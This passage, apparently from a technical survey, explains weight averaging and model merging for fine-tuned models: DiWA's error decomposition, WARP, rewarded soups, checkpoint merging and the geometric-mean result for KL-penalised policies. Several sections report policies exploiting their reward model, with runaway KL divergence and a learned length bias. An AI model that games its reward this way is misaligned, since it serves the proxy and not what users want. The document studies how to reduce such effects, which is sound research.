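Ramé, who later led *Rewarded soups*, worked out a theory of such averages with Kirchmeyer and colleagues. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) splits the expected error of an averaged network into four terms, using squared error as the loss. It studies image classifiers that have to work on a kind of image missing from their training data.

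Let $f(x,\theta)$ be a network's prediction for input $x$, and $y$ the right answer. Each run draws its training sample, seed and hyperparameters from the same distribution. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the mean prediction over all the runs that could have happened. The expected error of an average of $M$ networks is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(y-\bar f(x)\big)^2+\frac1M\,\mathrm{var}(x)+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov}(x)\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

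The first three terms are the error of a prediction ensemble. The variance of the mean of $M$ predictions is the sum of all $M^2$ variances and covariances, divided by $M^2$. Of these, $M$ are variances of a single run and $M(M-1)$ are covariances between two runs, which gives the two fractions.

**Bias** is the gap between the right answer and the mean prediction. $M$ does not appear in this term, so adding runs leaves it unchanged. Ramé and colleagues demonstrate this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training, with the relationship reversed at test time. Averaging does not help because all the runs learned the same misleading cue.

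**Variance** is the spread of single runs around the mean prediction, and averaging $M$ runs divides it by $M$. Ramé and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks and under some simplifying assumptions, variance grows as test inputs become less like the training inputs. The CLIP results fit this pattern.

**Covariance** measures how much two runs err in the same direction. If all the runs make identical predictions, the covariance equals the variance, and averaging does not reduce the variance.

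Averaging weights instead of predictions adds a **locality** term to the error, $\bar\Delta^2$, which is the expected squared distance from the average to the model farthest from it. More runs do not reduce this term and may increase it, since each new model could be the farthest.

The variance and covariance terms are easier to read together. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs' errors, so that $\mathrm{cov}=\rho\,\mathrm{var}$, they add up to

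$$\mathrm{var}\cdot\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big).$$

However many runs are averaged, a fraction $\rho$ of the variance remains. Suppose that the squared bias and the variance are both 1, and that locality is negligible:

| Runs averaged | Variance left, independent runs | Variance left, correlation 0.5 | Total error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
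| 4 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.625 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Whatever the correlation, averaging two runs achieves half of the possible reduction in variance, four runs achieve three quarters, and ten achieve 90%. After the first few runs, making them less alike helps more than adding others. In this example, going from four runs to ten lowers the variance by 0.075, while keeping four runs and halving their correlation to 0.25 lowers it by 0.19.

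### Making the runs less alike

Ramé and colleagues therefore averaged separate runs with different learning rates, dropout rates, image augmentations and numbers of training steps. Earlier methods had averaged checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during one run. To compare the two approaches, they took 60 separate runs and 60 checkpoints from one good run, ranked each group by validation accuracy and averaged the top $M$. The two averages performed about equally well at small $M$ and both improved as $M$ grew, but the average of separate runs gradually became the better one.

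If the runs differed too much, the average could perform worse than its members. This could happen with extreme hyperparameters or when the runs started with different weights for the final classification layer. More diverse models have a lower covariance, but their weights tend to be further apart, which increases the locality term.

On DomainBed, a benchmark of five image datasets, a single model reached a mean accuracy of 65.6% in the better of two set-ups. Averaging checkpoints from one run gave 67.1%, averaging 20 separate runs gave 67.6%, and averaging 60 gave 68.0%. So checkpoints from a single run were enough for most of the gain. Going from 20 runs to 60 added only 0.4 points, and part of that may come from differences in the data, because the 60 runs covered three different splits into training and validation sets.

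Changing the training objective is another way to make runs differ. On one DomainBed test, averaging models trained on a single standard objective gave 67.3% accuracy, and averaging models trained on three different objectives gave 68.4%. Ramé and colleagues attribute this gain to diversity. All three objectives used the same correct labels, so mixing objectives can help by lowering the covariance, even when there is no wrong objective to correct. A gain from averaging models trained on different rewards is therefore not enough to show that averaging corrected a wrong reward.

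### What the bias contains when the objective is a reward

For a policy, $f$ can stand for the log-probability of an output. The right answer is then $\hat f$, its log-probability under the policy that would be optimal for the user's reward. Write $f_R$ for its log-probability under the policy that is optimal for the proxy. The bias splits into two parts:

$$\hat f-\bar f=(\hat f-f_R)+(f_R-\bar f).$$

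The first part is the effect of reward misspecification. The second is any systematic failure to reach the proxy's optimum, for instance because every run stops early. As the number of runs grows, the average converges to $\bar f$, the mean policy this recipe produces for this proxy, so both parts remain.

The two parts can partly offset each other. In the one-dimensional example with the user's optimum at 0 and the proxy's at 2, runs that stop at 1.5 on average have a bias of 1.5. Training them to convergence would increase the bias to 2. An average closer to the proxy's optimum is therefore not necessarily better for the user.

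Some of the assumptions behind the supervised result are doubtful here, including the assumption that the loss is convex. Squared error is convex, so an averaged prediction never does worse than its members do on average, but this is not guaranteed for rewards. For example, if one policy has learned to put its conclusion at the start of an answer and another has learned to put it at the end, a blend of the two may sometimes do both or neither.

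Reinforcement learning runs can also scatter differently from supervised runs. Supervised runs learn from a fixed set of right answers, while a policy in reinforcement learning trains on its own outputs. A small early difference changes what the policy samples, and so what it learns from next. Runs can then end up in separate groups, like the successful and collapsed runs of Pant and colleagues. Averaging such runs mixes working policies with broken ones, so a developer would do better to discard the broken ones first.

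The theory also does not ensure locality, meaning that separate runs stay close enough for their weights to be averaged. This has to be tested on actual policies.

### WARP: merging separately trained policies

The main test is in *WARP* (2024), where Ramé, Ferret and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a language model, to be a better conversational assistant. A single reward model scored its answers. Their method, weight averaged rewarded policies (WARP), averages weights at three stages, each for a different purpose.

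WARP's first stage takes place within each run. Its KL penalty uses a moving average of the policy's past weights as the reference, instead of a fixed model. After every step, this average shifts 1% of the way towards the current policy. The penalty is strict at first and loosens as the average moves.

With a fixed reference model, the penalty strength was hard to tune. The reward levelled off at about −0.62 with $\beta=0.1$ and at about −0.46 with $\beta=0.01$. Without a penalty, the reward rose sharply while the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, which the researchers regard as reward hacking. The moving average gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than any of these settings.

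This stage uses averaging to build the reference model and does not merge the policies themselves. SALSA, a method from *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, does the same. It averages two supervised models and uses the result as the reference model for ordinary reinforcement learning. On three open language models, the resulting policies consistently beat those trained with a standard reference model. This suggests that an averaged model is a better reference for training, but it doesn't show what happens when finished policies are averaged.

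In its second stage, WARP merges policies from several runs that start from the same model and train on the same reward, with the prompts in a different order. Ramé and colleagues found that the resulting updates were close to orthogonal. They cite angles of 40° to 80° for supervised fine-tuning and suspect that reinforcement learning gives wider ones because each policy trains on its own outputs. Updates from the same reward can therefore differ about as much as updates from different tasks, and plain averaging shortens them just as much.

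To avoid this, WARP uses spherical linear interpolation, which follows an arc between the two updates instead of a straight line. For updates $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ at an angle $\Omega$, the merged model is

$$\theta_0+\frac{\sin\big((1-\lambda)\Omega\big)}{\sin\Omega}\,\tau_1+\frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\tau_2 .$$

If both updates have the same length, the merged update has that length too. With equal weights ($\lambda=\tfrac12$), the formula simplifies to the plain average of the updates multiplied by $1/\cos(\Omega/2)$, a factor of about 1.41 for orthogonal updates. WARP applies the formula to each layer separately.

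WARP's third stage moves the merged policy part of the way back towards the model the runs started from. Varying how far it moves gives a curve of reward against KL. Another round of training can then start from a point on this curve, usually 30% of the way from the starting model to the merged policy.

### What merging two orthogonal updates does

Suppose that each update is the sum of a part that every run on this reward learns and a part due to chance, and that the chance parts are orthogonal to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between two updates is then the fraction of an update's squared length that comes from the shared part. If the cosine were 0.05, for example, the shared part would be 22% as long as the whole update.

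Plain averaging of two such updates keeps the shared part at full size and shrinks the chance part to 71% of its length. Spherical interpolation makes both parts 1.41 times as long as plain averaging does, so the chance part is as long as in a single run and the shared part is 1.41 times as long. Both methods improve the ratio of shared to chance movement by the same amount, but plain averaging gives a similar reward at a lower KL, while spherical interpolation gives a higher reward at a similar KL.

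Ramé and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this account. Plain averaging clearly lowered the KL and had less effect on the reward. Spherical interpolation raised the reward above that of both original policies and slightly increased the KL. Merging up to five policies strengthened both patterns. Scaling the plain average beyond its normal length brought it close to the spherical one at low KL, but it still did worse at high KL.

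The shared part also includes whatever the runs learned from the reward model's errors. Plain averaging preserves this, while spherical interpolation amplifies it. If the reward model is badly wrong, spherical interpolation can therefore move a policy further from what users want than any of the runs it merges.

### The results, and who judged them

The merged policies gave more reward at a given KL than the runs they came from. Moving them back towards the initial model produced a curve of reward against KL that lay above the runs' training curves, and merging five policies gave the best curve. Repeating the procedure improved the curve each time, though by less after a few rounds.

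On this measure, merging separate runs helped beyond the effect of shortening the update. Moving a single run back towards its start gave a much smaller gain than merging two runs first. Averaging four late checkpoints from one run before moving back did not help.

However, the researchers scored the policies with the same reward model that had trained them. It was the largest available, so they had no stronger one to check the results with. They acknowledge that it matches human preferences well only at low KL and that policies can exploit it at higher KL. The curves therefore show that merging reduced variance in optimizing the proxy reward, but not whether the user's reward also rose.

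Two other tests did not use this reward model. One compared the policies' answers to held-out prompts with those of three competing models from Mistral. Each comparison received a score from −1.5 (the competitor's answer was "much better") to +1.5. The paper cites work on language models as judges for this method.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
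| Earlier public release (Gemma 1.1) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving reference model | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third round | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The step from one run to the first round is the most informative because each of the two policies merged in that round trained for about as long as the single run. Merging them added 0.05 to 0.07, only about a tenth of the difference between a tie and a "slightly better". By the third round, WARP had used 46,000 training steps across six runs, against 9,000 for the single run, so the later gains may partly reflect the extra training. After the third round, scores stopped rising even though the proxy reward was still improving.

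The other test compared the third-round policy with Gemma 1.1 on six standard benchmarks. The third-round policy scored higher on all six, with 66.8% against 55.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

### Merging checkpoints from a single run

Training separate models takes a lot of compute, so later work has tried averaging checkpoints from a single run, which takes less. This can cancel fluctuations from step to step, but it cannot remove variation due to the seed, the data order or the early course of training, because the checkpoints share all three.

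Those fluctuations can be large when training is unstable. In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to play a card game where the goal is to combine the numbers on the cards to make 24. During training, they repeatedly merged all past checkpoints with TIES. The merged model was steadier than the current policy and played better.

Wei and colleagues merged policies and used the result as a teacher, rewarding a student policy for reasoning in a similar way. The student won 53.5% of games, compared with 44.5% for an earlier method that used GPT-4o, a much more capable model, as the teacher. Because the reported win rate is the student's, it reflects the value of a steady teacher more than that of averaging itself.

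Plain averaging had little variance to remove in a more stable run. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a reward for correct final answers. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the best of 19 checkpoints scored 50.83%. An average of three late checkpoints scored the same, and an average of six scored 49.17%.

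The researchers got better results with SURGE, which recombines two checkpoints instead of averaging them. For each weight matrix, it splits the more accurate checkpoint's update into directions ordered by strength. It keeps the part of that update within a block formed by the strongest directions, and takes everything outside the block from a second checkpoint that gives shorter answers. The resulting policy scored 54.17%, compared with a mean of 47.29% when the directions were chosen at random, so the choice of directions mattered.

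AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the researchers sampled four answers to each, so the lead over the best checkpoint is four correct answers out of 120. More convincingly, the method beat both of its source checkpoints on all nine mathematics benchmarks. Yang and colleagues chose the block size partly from these mathematics results, but then applied the same rule unchanged to a coding model. On that model, SURGE beat the best checkpoint by 0.9 points on one of two benchmarks and tied with the more accurate source on the other. SURGE thus improved on checkpoints from a single run, but probably not by cancelling chance errors, since averaging should have done that too.

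### How long to train before merging

A longer run has more time to learn, but also more time to drift away from the others. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, analyse this trade-off for models trained on different tasks. They bound the merged model's error by two quantities. One falls as training gets longer, because the models fit their data better. The other reflects how much the merged weights would change if one training example were different, and it grows with training. Its bound is

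$$16\,\eta^2\sum_i \lambda_i K_i\Big(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}+\frac{3b_i}{n_i}\zeta_i^2\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is model $i$'s weight in the average. That model trains for $K_i$ steps on $n_i$ examples in batches of $b_i$. The noise in its gradients is $\sigma_i^2$, and $\zeta_i^2$ measures how much its task's gradients differ from the average over tasks.

When all the models train on one task, $\zeta_i^2$ is zero. If they also share the same settings and have equal weights, the sum reduces to $16\eta^2K\sigma^2/n$, which does not depend on the number of models. This part of the bound therefore does not capture the reduction in variance that makes same-reward averaging worthwhile. The actual error can still fall as models are added, because the bound is only an upper limit.

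Li and colleagues tested their predictions on image classifiers trained for 1,000 to 4,000 steps. Longer training improved the merged model for some networks and worsened it for others. In WARP, by contrast, training the policies for longer, up to 9,000 steps, improved the merged model at both high and low KL, probably because policies trained on the same reward have no conflicting tasks to make their weights diverge. Experiment is still the best way to find the right training length for same-reward runs.

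### An error that merging kept

WARP also gives an example of a bias that averaging did not remove. Reward models often prefer longer answers, and policies learn to exploit this. In WARP, answers became longer as the KL increased. Repeated merging made the problem worse, with the third round's policies writing longer answers than the first round's at the same KL. Every run had learned the preference from the same reward model, so no run had an opposite error to cancel it.

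Ramé and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the reward. In one extra run, they subtracted 0.0005 times an answer's length from its score, and the policy's answers became much shorter. They then merged this policy with one trained without the penalty. The merged policy had less length bias and a better trade-off between reward and KL. The researchers attributed the better trade-off to greater diversity between the two policies, which would be a reduction in variance. The shorter answers came from the difference between the two rewards.

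## Averaging models trained on different rewards: how it can correct a wrong reward

WARP's length bias shrank only when one of the two merged policies was trained on a different reward. Rewarded soups, which Rame and colleagues proposed a year earlier, gives every model in the average its own reward.

### The rewarded-soups algorithm

Developers first choose $N$ proxy rewards and run reinforcement learning once on each, starting from the same model and changing only the reward. This produces models with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$. The runs don't exchange information, so they can take place on different machines or at different times.

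Developers can choose the coefficients $\lambda_i$ once they have a way to score outputs by the user's reward, for instance by asking users to rate samples. They draw many sets of coefficients at random, all non-negative and summing to 1 within each set, and form the average $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$ for each set. They keep the average that scores best on validation prompts.

Reward mixing needs a separate training run for every weighting. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings of two rewards and 1,001 weightings of five. Rewarded soups needs only two runs and five runs, respectively, and the rest of the work is generating and scoring outputs. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) point out in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* that even this can take a lot of compute. If developers already know how much the user cares about each reward, they can reduce the compute by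 using those preference weights as the averaging coefficients.

The rating of the model chosen by the search also tends to be too high. Suppose 11 averaged models are equally good and each one's mean rating has an independent standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 11 ratings would exceed the true value by about 0.16 on average. Developers therefore need fresh samples to measure how good the chosen model is.

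### Cancelling errors and choosing coefficients

Averaging models trained on different proxy rewards can correct a wrong reward because the proxies' errors may cancel, even if nobody ever learns the user's reward. Choosing the averaging coefficients can correct more, but it uses information that was missing during training.

The one-dimensional example separates the two. The user's optimum is at 0, each model's position equals the error in its proxy reward, and the loss is the squared distance from 0. This time there are no chance errors.

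| Errors of the two proxies | One model picked at random | Equal-weight average | Better single model, chosen by the user's reward | Best average, chosen by the user's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| +2 and −1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| +2 and +1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 and +2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With errors of +2 and −2, the equal-weight average has no error. With +2 and −1, it has a loss of 0.25, which someone who can measure the user's reward can eliminate by choosing coefficients of 1/3 and 2/3. With +2 and +1, searching for the best coefficients selects the better single model, as before, and averaging doesn't help. A fair test of rewarded soups should therefore also include a comparison with the best single model, chosen using the user's reward.

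Proxy errors cancel in a fixed average in much the same way that same-reward averaging reduces variance, except that the proxy varies instead of the seed. If each proxy's error is the sum of a shared part $s$ and an independent part with mean 0 and variance $v$, the equal-weight average of $N$ models has an expected loss of $s^2+v/N$. Adding proxies reduces only the $v/N$ term.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for policies trained on the average prediction of $n$ reward models. Under what they call mild assumptions, the policy's reward approaches the ideal at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. This can only happen if the reward models have no error in common, because a shared error would remain in their average. They also show that the harm from a wrong reward grows as the KL penalty weakens.

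### Lemma 1: some average is optimal

Rame and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives two conditions under which some choice of coefficients produces an average that is optimal for the user's reward $\hat R$. The first is that $\hat R$ is a weighted sum of the proxies, $\hat R=\sum_i\hat\mu_iR_i$, where the preference weights $\hat\mu_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The second is that the averages cover the Pareto front, meaning that for every model on the front, some average gets the same score on every proxy.

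To prove this, take a model $\theta$ that is optimal for $\hat R$. If it were not on the Pareto front, another model would score at least as high on every proxy and higher on at least one. That model would have a higher $\hat R$, which is impossible. So $\theta$ is on the front, and by assumption some average has the same proxy scores and hence the same $\hat R$. (If some preference weights are zero, the other model might only tie with $\theta$. It would then be optimal too, and the argument can use it instead.)

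This proof would work for any collection of models that covers the front, such as the results of a very large number of reward-mixing runs. Applying it to weight averages relies on the assumption that they cover the front, which Rame and colleagues call a working hypothesis and test by experiment. Since nobody knows the true front, they compare the averages with models trained by reward mixing under the same procedure.

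This hypothesis is much stronger than linear mode connectivity. Suppose one model scores 1 on the first proxy and 0 on the second, and another scores the reverse. A midpoint that scores 0.5 on both satisfies connectivity. But if the same training procedure could produce a model that scores 0.75 on both, the midpoint is not on the front.

The hypothesis can also fail. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that for some networks and rewards, no average is optimal with a KL penalty. In *LEMUR* (2026), two policies for a simulated running robot started from the same weights and were trained on learned versions of rather similar rewards, but every average of them performed poorly.

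Rame and colleagues list the restriction to weighted sums as a limitation, since many human preferences are not linear. But the proof works for any user's reward that depends only on a model's average proxy scores and rises with each of them. For example, it covers a user who judges a model by the lower of its average helpfulness and its average safety, but not one who judges each answer by the lower of that answer's two scores. A model that alternates between helpful but dangerous answers and safe but useless ones can have decent averages on both, yet the second user would dislike every answer.

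### Lemmas 2 and 3: quadratic rewards

In a simplified setting, Rame and colleagues prove that averages are optimal instead of assuming it. For Lemma 2, every proxy reward falls off from its peak at the same rate in all directions:

$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\,\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is both the peak and the model that training on $R_i$ produces, and $\eta_i>0$ is the reward's curvature. At the peak of $\hat R=\sum_i\hat\mu_iR_i$ the gradient is zero, so

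$$\sum_i\hat\mu_i\eta_i(\hat\theta-\theta_i)=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\hat\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad
\lambda_i=\frac{\hat\mu_i\eta_i}{\sum_k\hat\mu_k\eta_k}.$$

These coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, so the optimum is a weighted average of the trained models. Each coefficient is proportional to the corresponding preference weight times the curvature. Using the preference weights as coefficients therefore gives the optimum only when all the curvatures are equal.

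In the earlier case, with peaks at +2 and −2 and curvatures of 3 and 1, the optimum for a user who cares equally about both rewards is at +1, which corresponds to coefficients of 3/4 and 1/4. The user's loss there is 6, compared with 8 at the midpoint, which is the result of using the equal preference weights as coefficients.

Curvature also depends on the units of the reward. Scoring outputs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies $\eta_i$ by 100 but does not move the peak. A preference weight therefore means little unless the rewards share a scale.

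Lemma 3 covers two rewards whose curvatures also differ from one direction to another. Let $\eta_1^j$ and $\eta_2^j$ be the curvatures in direction $j$, and let $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ be the user's preference weights, which again sum to 1. In each direction, the best point lies a fraction

$$\hat\lambda^j=\frac{\hat\mu_2\,\eta_2^j}{\hat\mu_1\,\eta_1^j+\hat\mu_2\,\eta_2^j}$$

of the way from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. An average has to use the same fraction $\lambda$ in every direction. Compared with the best possible model, it loses

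$$\sum_j p_j\,(\lambda-\hat\lambda^j)^2,\qquad p_j=\big(\hat\mu_1\eta_1^j+\hat\mu_2\eta_2^j\big)(\theta_1^j-\theta_2^j)^2 .$$

The best single $\lambda$ is the mean of the $\hat\lambda^j$ weighted by $p_j$, which makes the remaining loss proportional to their variance. Rame and colleagues then bound this variance with a standard inequality that applies to any quantity with a known mean and range.

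Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction, whichever is larger. Let $\Delta$ be the gap, the amount by which each model beats the other on its own reward, and assume that it is the same for both. Write $c=\hat\mu_1\hat\mu_2$ for the product of the two preference weights. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{c^2\,(M-1)^2}{c\,(M-1)^2+M}\;\Delta .$$

With equal preferences ($c=\tfrac14$) and a gap of 1, this simplifies to $\tfrac14\big(\tfrac{M-1}{M+1}\big)^2$. The bound is 0.028 for a curvature ratio of 2 and 0.167 for a ratio of 10, and it never reaches 0.25.

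For comparison, suppose that each model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. Either model alone gives this user 0.5, and the midpoint gives 0.75. The best possible model gives at most 0.778 when the ratio is 2 and at most 0.917 when it is 10. Averaging therefore achieves at least 90% of the possible gain over a single model when the ratio is 2, and at least 60% when it is 10.

The worst case occurs when the two rewards are sensitive to different things. For example, one direction in weight space might control an answer's tone and another its length, with one reward ten times as sensitive to tone as the other, and the other ten times as sensitive to length. The ideal model would take its tone almost entirely from one trained model and its length almost entirely from the other, but averaging puts both halfway between the two models.

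Some merging methods give each parameter its own coefficient, based on an estimate of its curvature. Rame and colleagues suggest combining these methods with rewarded soups, but note that the estimates are hard to compute for networks with billions of parameters.

This analysis assumes the rewards are quadratic, which is reasonable only while the models stay close together, so the length of training matters here too. After one step of plain gradient descent from a shared start, averaging the models gives the same result as taking a step on the weighted sum of the rewards, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. After that, each run computes its gradients at different weights, and the results of the two methods diverge.

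Ghari and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that merges the runs every $m$ steps and restarts all of them from the merged model. Merging after every step is reward mixing, and merging only at the end is rewarded soups. They bound the final model's loss for smooth, strongly convex losses. One part of the bound grows with $(m-1)^2$, another may shrink as $m$ grows, and the bound is tighter when the rewards have similar optima. They advise choosing $m$ with validation data, because a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better model.

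### The exact result for training with a KL penalty

For policies trained with a KL penalty, there is an exact result that doesn't require quadratic rewards. It starts from the optimal policy for a single reward, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)$. If $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to 1, then $R=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) substitutes this into the training objective, which for any policy $q$ becomes

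$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Since the divergence is zero only when $q=\pi^*$, $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and any other policy loses exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

Now let $\pi_i^*$ be the optimal policy for $R_i$, with the same $\beta$ and reference model for every reward. For a weighted sum of the rewards whose weights $\mu_i$ add up to 1, the optimal policy is

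$$\pi_\mu^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_i\mu_iR_i\Big)
=\prod_i\Big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R_i/\beta}\Big)^{\mu_i}
\;\propto\;\prod_i(\pi_i^*)^{\mu_i}.$$

The middle step works because the exponents on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ add up to 1. The optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the separate optimal policies, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. Averaging the separate policies' log-probabilities, with the preference weights as the averaging weights, gives exactly this policy after rescaling.

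For example, suppose a model can give a detailed, balanced or brief answer, and the reference model assigns all three the same probability. A completeness reward scores them 3, 2 and 0, a brevity reward scores them 0, 2 and 3, and $\beta=1$.

| Policy | Detailed | Balanced | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Optimal for completeness | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Optimal for brevity | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 |
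| Random choice between those two policies | 0.370 | 0.259 | 0.370 |
| Optimal for both rewards, weighted equally | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 |
| Optimal for both, completeness weighted 3 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.111 |

With equal weights, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.705\times0.035}=0.157$ for the detailed answer, 0.157 for the brief one and 0.259 for the balanced one. Dividing each by their sum, 0.573, gives probabilities of 0.274, 0.274 and 0.452, which are the optimal policy for the equally weighted sum of the rewards.

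The balanced answer is now the most likely, although it isn't the most likely under either separate policy. Both policies give it a moderate probability, whereas each other answer is very unlikely under one of them. Choosing between the policies at random averages the probabilities themselves, which gives the balanced answer a probability of 0.259.

The combined policy is also much closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.030, against 0.385 for each separate policy. The two rewards partly cancel, so the optimum for their sum is close to the reference model, and the shorter update does not need correcting in this case.

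The result assumes a shared $\beta$. If the runs used different penalties $\beta_i$, the geometric mean with coefficients $\lambda_i$ is optimal for a sum of the rewards weighted in proportion to $\lambda_i/\beta_i$, so halving one run's penalty doubles the weight of its reward relative to the others.

GRPO complicates this further because it usually divides rewards by their spread within each prompt, which discards their scale. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) found that a policy trained this way on a mixed reward moves about as far from the reference model as one trained on a single reward. They had to strengthen their combined policies to match that mixed-reward policy.

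Hamidieh and colleagues also tested the identity on mathematics problems, with one policy trained for correct answers and another trained on a reward for response length. They combined the two policies' log-probabilities and compared the result with policies trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. The combination was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained policies in accuracy and within 15 tokens in mean length, while the best single policy could be off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. This supports the identity, but they ran both policies and did not average their weights.

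### From log-probabilities to weights

Averaging weights approximates this geometric mean, with several sources of error.

Real training runs don't reach the optimal policies exactly. If every log-probability is within $L$ of its optimal value, the geometric mean's log-probabilities are within $2L$ of theirs after rescaling. By the formula above, the loss is then at most $2\beta L$. Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound. Hamidieh and colleagues note that any trained policy $\pi_i$ is exactly optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The geometric mean is therefore optimal for the weighted sum of the rewards the policies learned, which may differ from the ones they were trained on.

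The identity applies to complete answers, but language models generate one token at a time. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the common approximation of averaging the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities. This gives the exact geometric mean for each token, but the result can still differ from the geometric mean over whole answers, which also favours openings after which the policies agree on how to continue.

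The last step, from logits to weights, relies on the earlier Taylor argument, so it has the same error. Shi and colleagues note that this error disappears when the models differ only in a final linear layer, because the logits are then linear in the weights that changed.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) removes this error by replacing the network during training with its first-order approximation around the starting weights, so updates for different preferences add up exactly. Erdogan trained a 1-billion-parameter model once for helpfulness and once for verbosity, and compared combinations of these linearised updates with combinations of ordinary ones. The linearised updates gave smoother trade-offs and usually more helpful answers at similar verbosity. The difference was greatest when the verbosity update was scaled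 up to five times its normal size, where some of the ordinary combinations lost much of their helpfulness. The evidence is limited to one small model and, for the generated answers, 100 test prompts, but it is consistent with the Taylor argument.

The geometric mean and Lemma 2 seem to disagree about copying the preference weights. The KL penalty resolves this. For a small update $\tau$ from the reference model, the penalised objective for reward $i$ is approximately

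$$\text{constant}+g_i^\top\tau-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tau^\top F\tau,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the expected reward and $F$ is the curvature of the KL divergence. $F$ depends on the reference model and not on the reward, so every penalised objective has the same curvature. The best update for reward $i$ is $\tau_i=F^{-1}g_i/\beta$ (if $F$ is invertible), and the best update for the weighted sum is $\sum_i\mu_i\tau_i$.

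When the penalty is strong, the curvatures match, so using the preference weights as the averaging coefficients is nearly optimal. As the penalty weakens, the policies move further and the curvatures of the rewards, which this approximation leaves out, start to matter. Developers who train without a penalty therefore have more reason to search for the coefficients instead.

### Which errors averaging can correct

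How well averaging can correct a misspecified reward depends on how closely some weighted sum of the proxies matches the user's reward. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that if the sum is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's reward on every output, apart from a constant for each prompt, the corresponding product of policies loses at most $2\varepsilon$.

**Wrong weights** are the easiest error to correct. To teach a simulated humanoid to run, Rame and colleagues used rewards of the form speed minus $\alpha$ times effort, with $\alpha=0$ in one training run and $\alpha=1$ in the other. If a user wants $\alpha=0.3$, their reward is exactly 0.7 times the first run's reward plus 0.3 times the second's. An equal-weight average would aim at $\alpha=0.5$, so the coefficients have to be chosen to correct the rest of the error.

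However, this works only if the user's weight lies between the proxies' weights. If the user wants $\alpha=2$, the matching coefficients are −1 and 2, but an average's coefficients must lie between 0 and 1. Using coefficients outside that range is possible but risky. When Shi and colleagues merged two safety-trained models with weights of 5 and −4, the merged model just repeated one word.

**Too narrow a scope** can be corrected if the proxies cover different parts of the domain. A city's average traffic speed is a weighted sum of the speeds on its highways and on its local streets, so averaging a model trained on one with a model trained on the other can cover the whole city, even though each proxy is too narrow. Rame and colleagues' experiment on locating objects in images similarly uses separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the three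 accuracies, with weights set by how common each size is. But if all the proxies leave out the local streets, no choice of coefficients can correct the omission.

**A missing criterion** is a more general form of the same problem. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, a policy sets social-distancing rules during an epidemic. The user's reward penalizes health, economic and political harm, but the proxy ignores the political harm. Separate models for health and the economy would not fix this, because no weighted sum of their rewards includes political harm.

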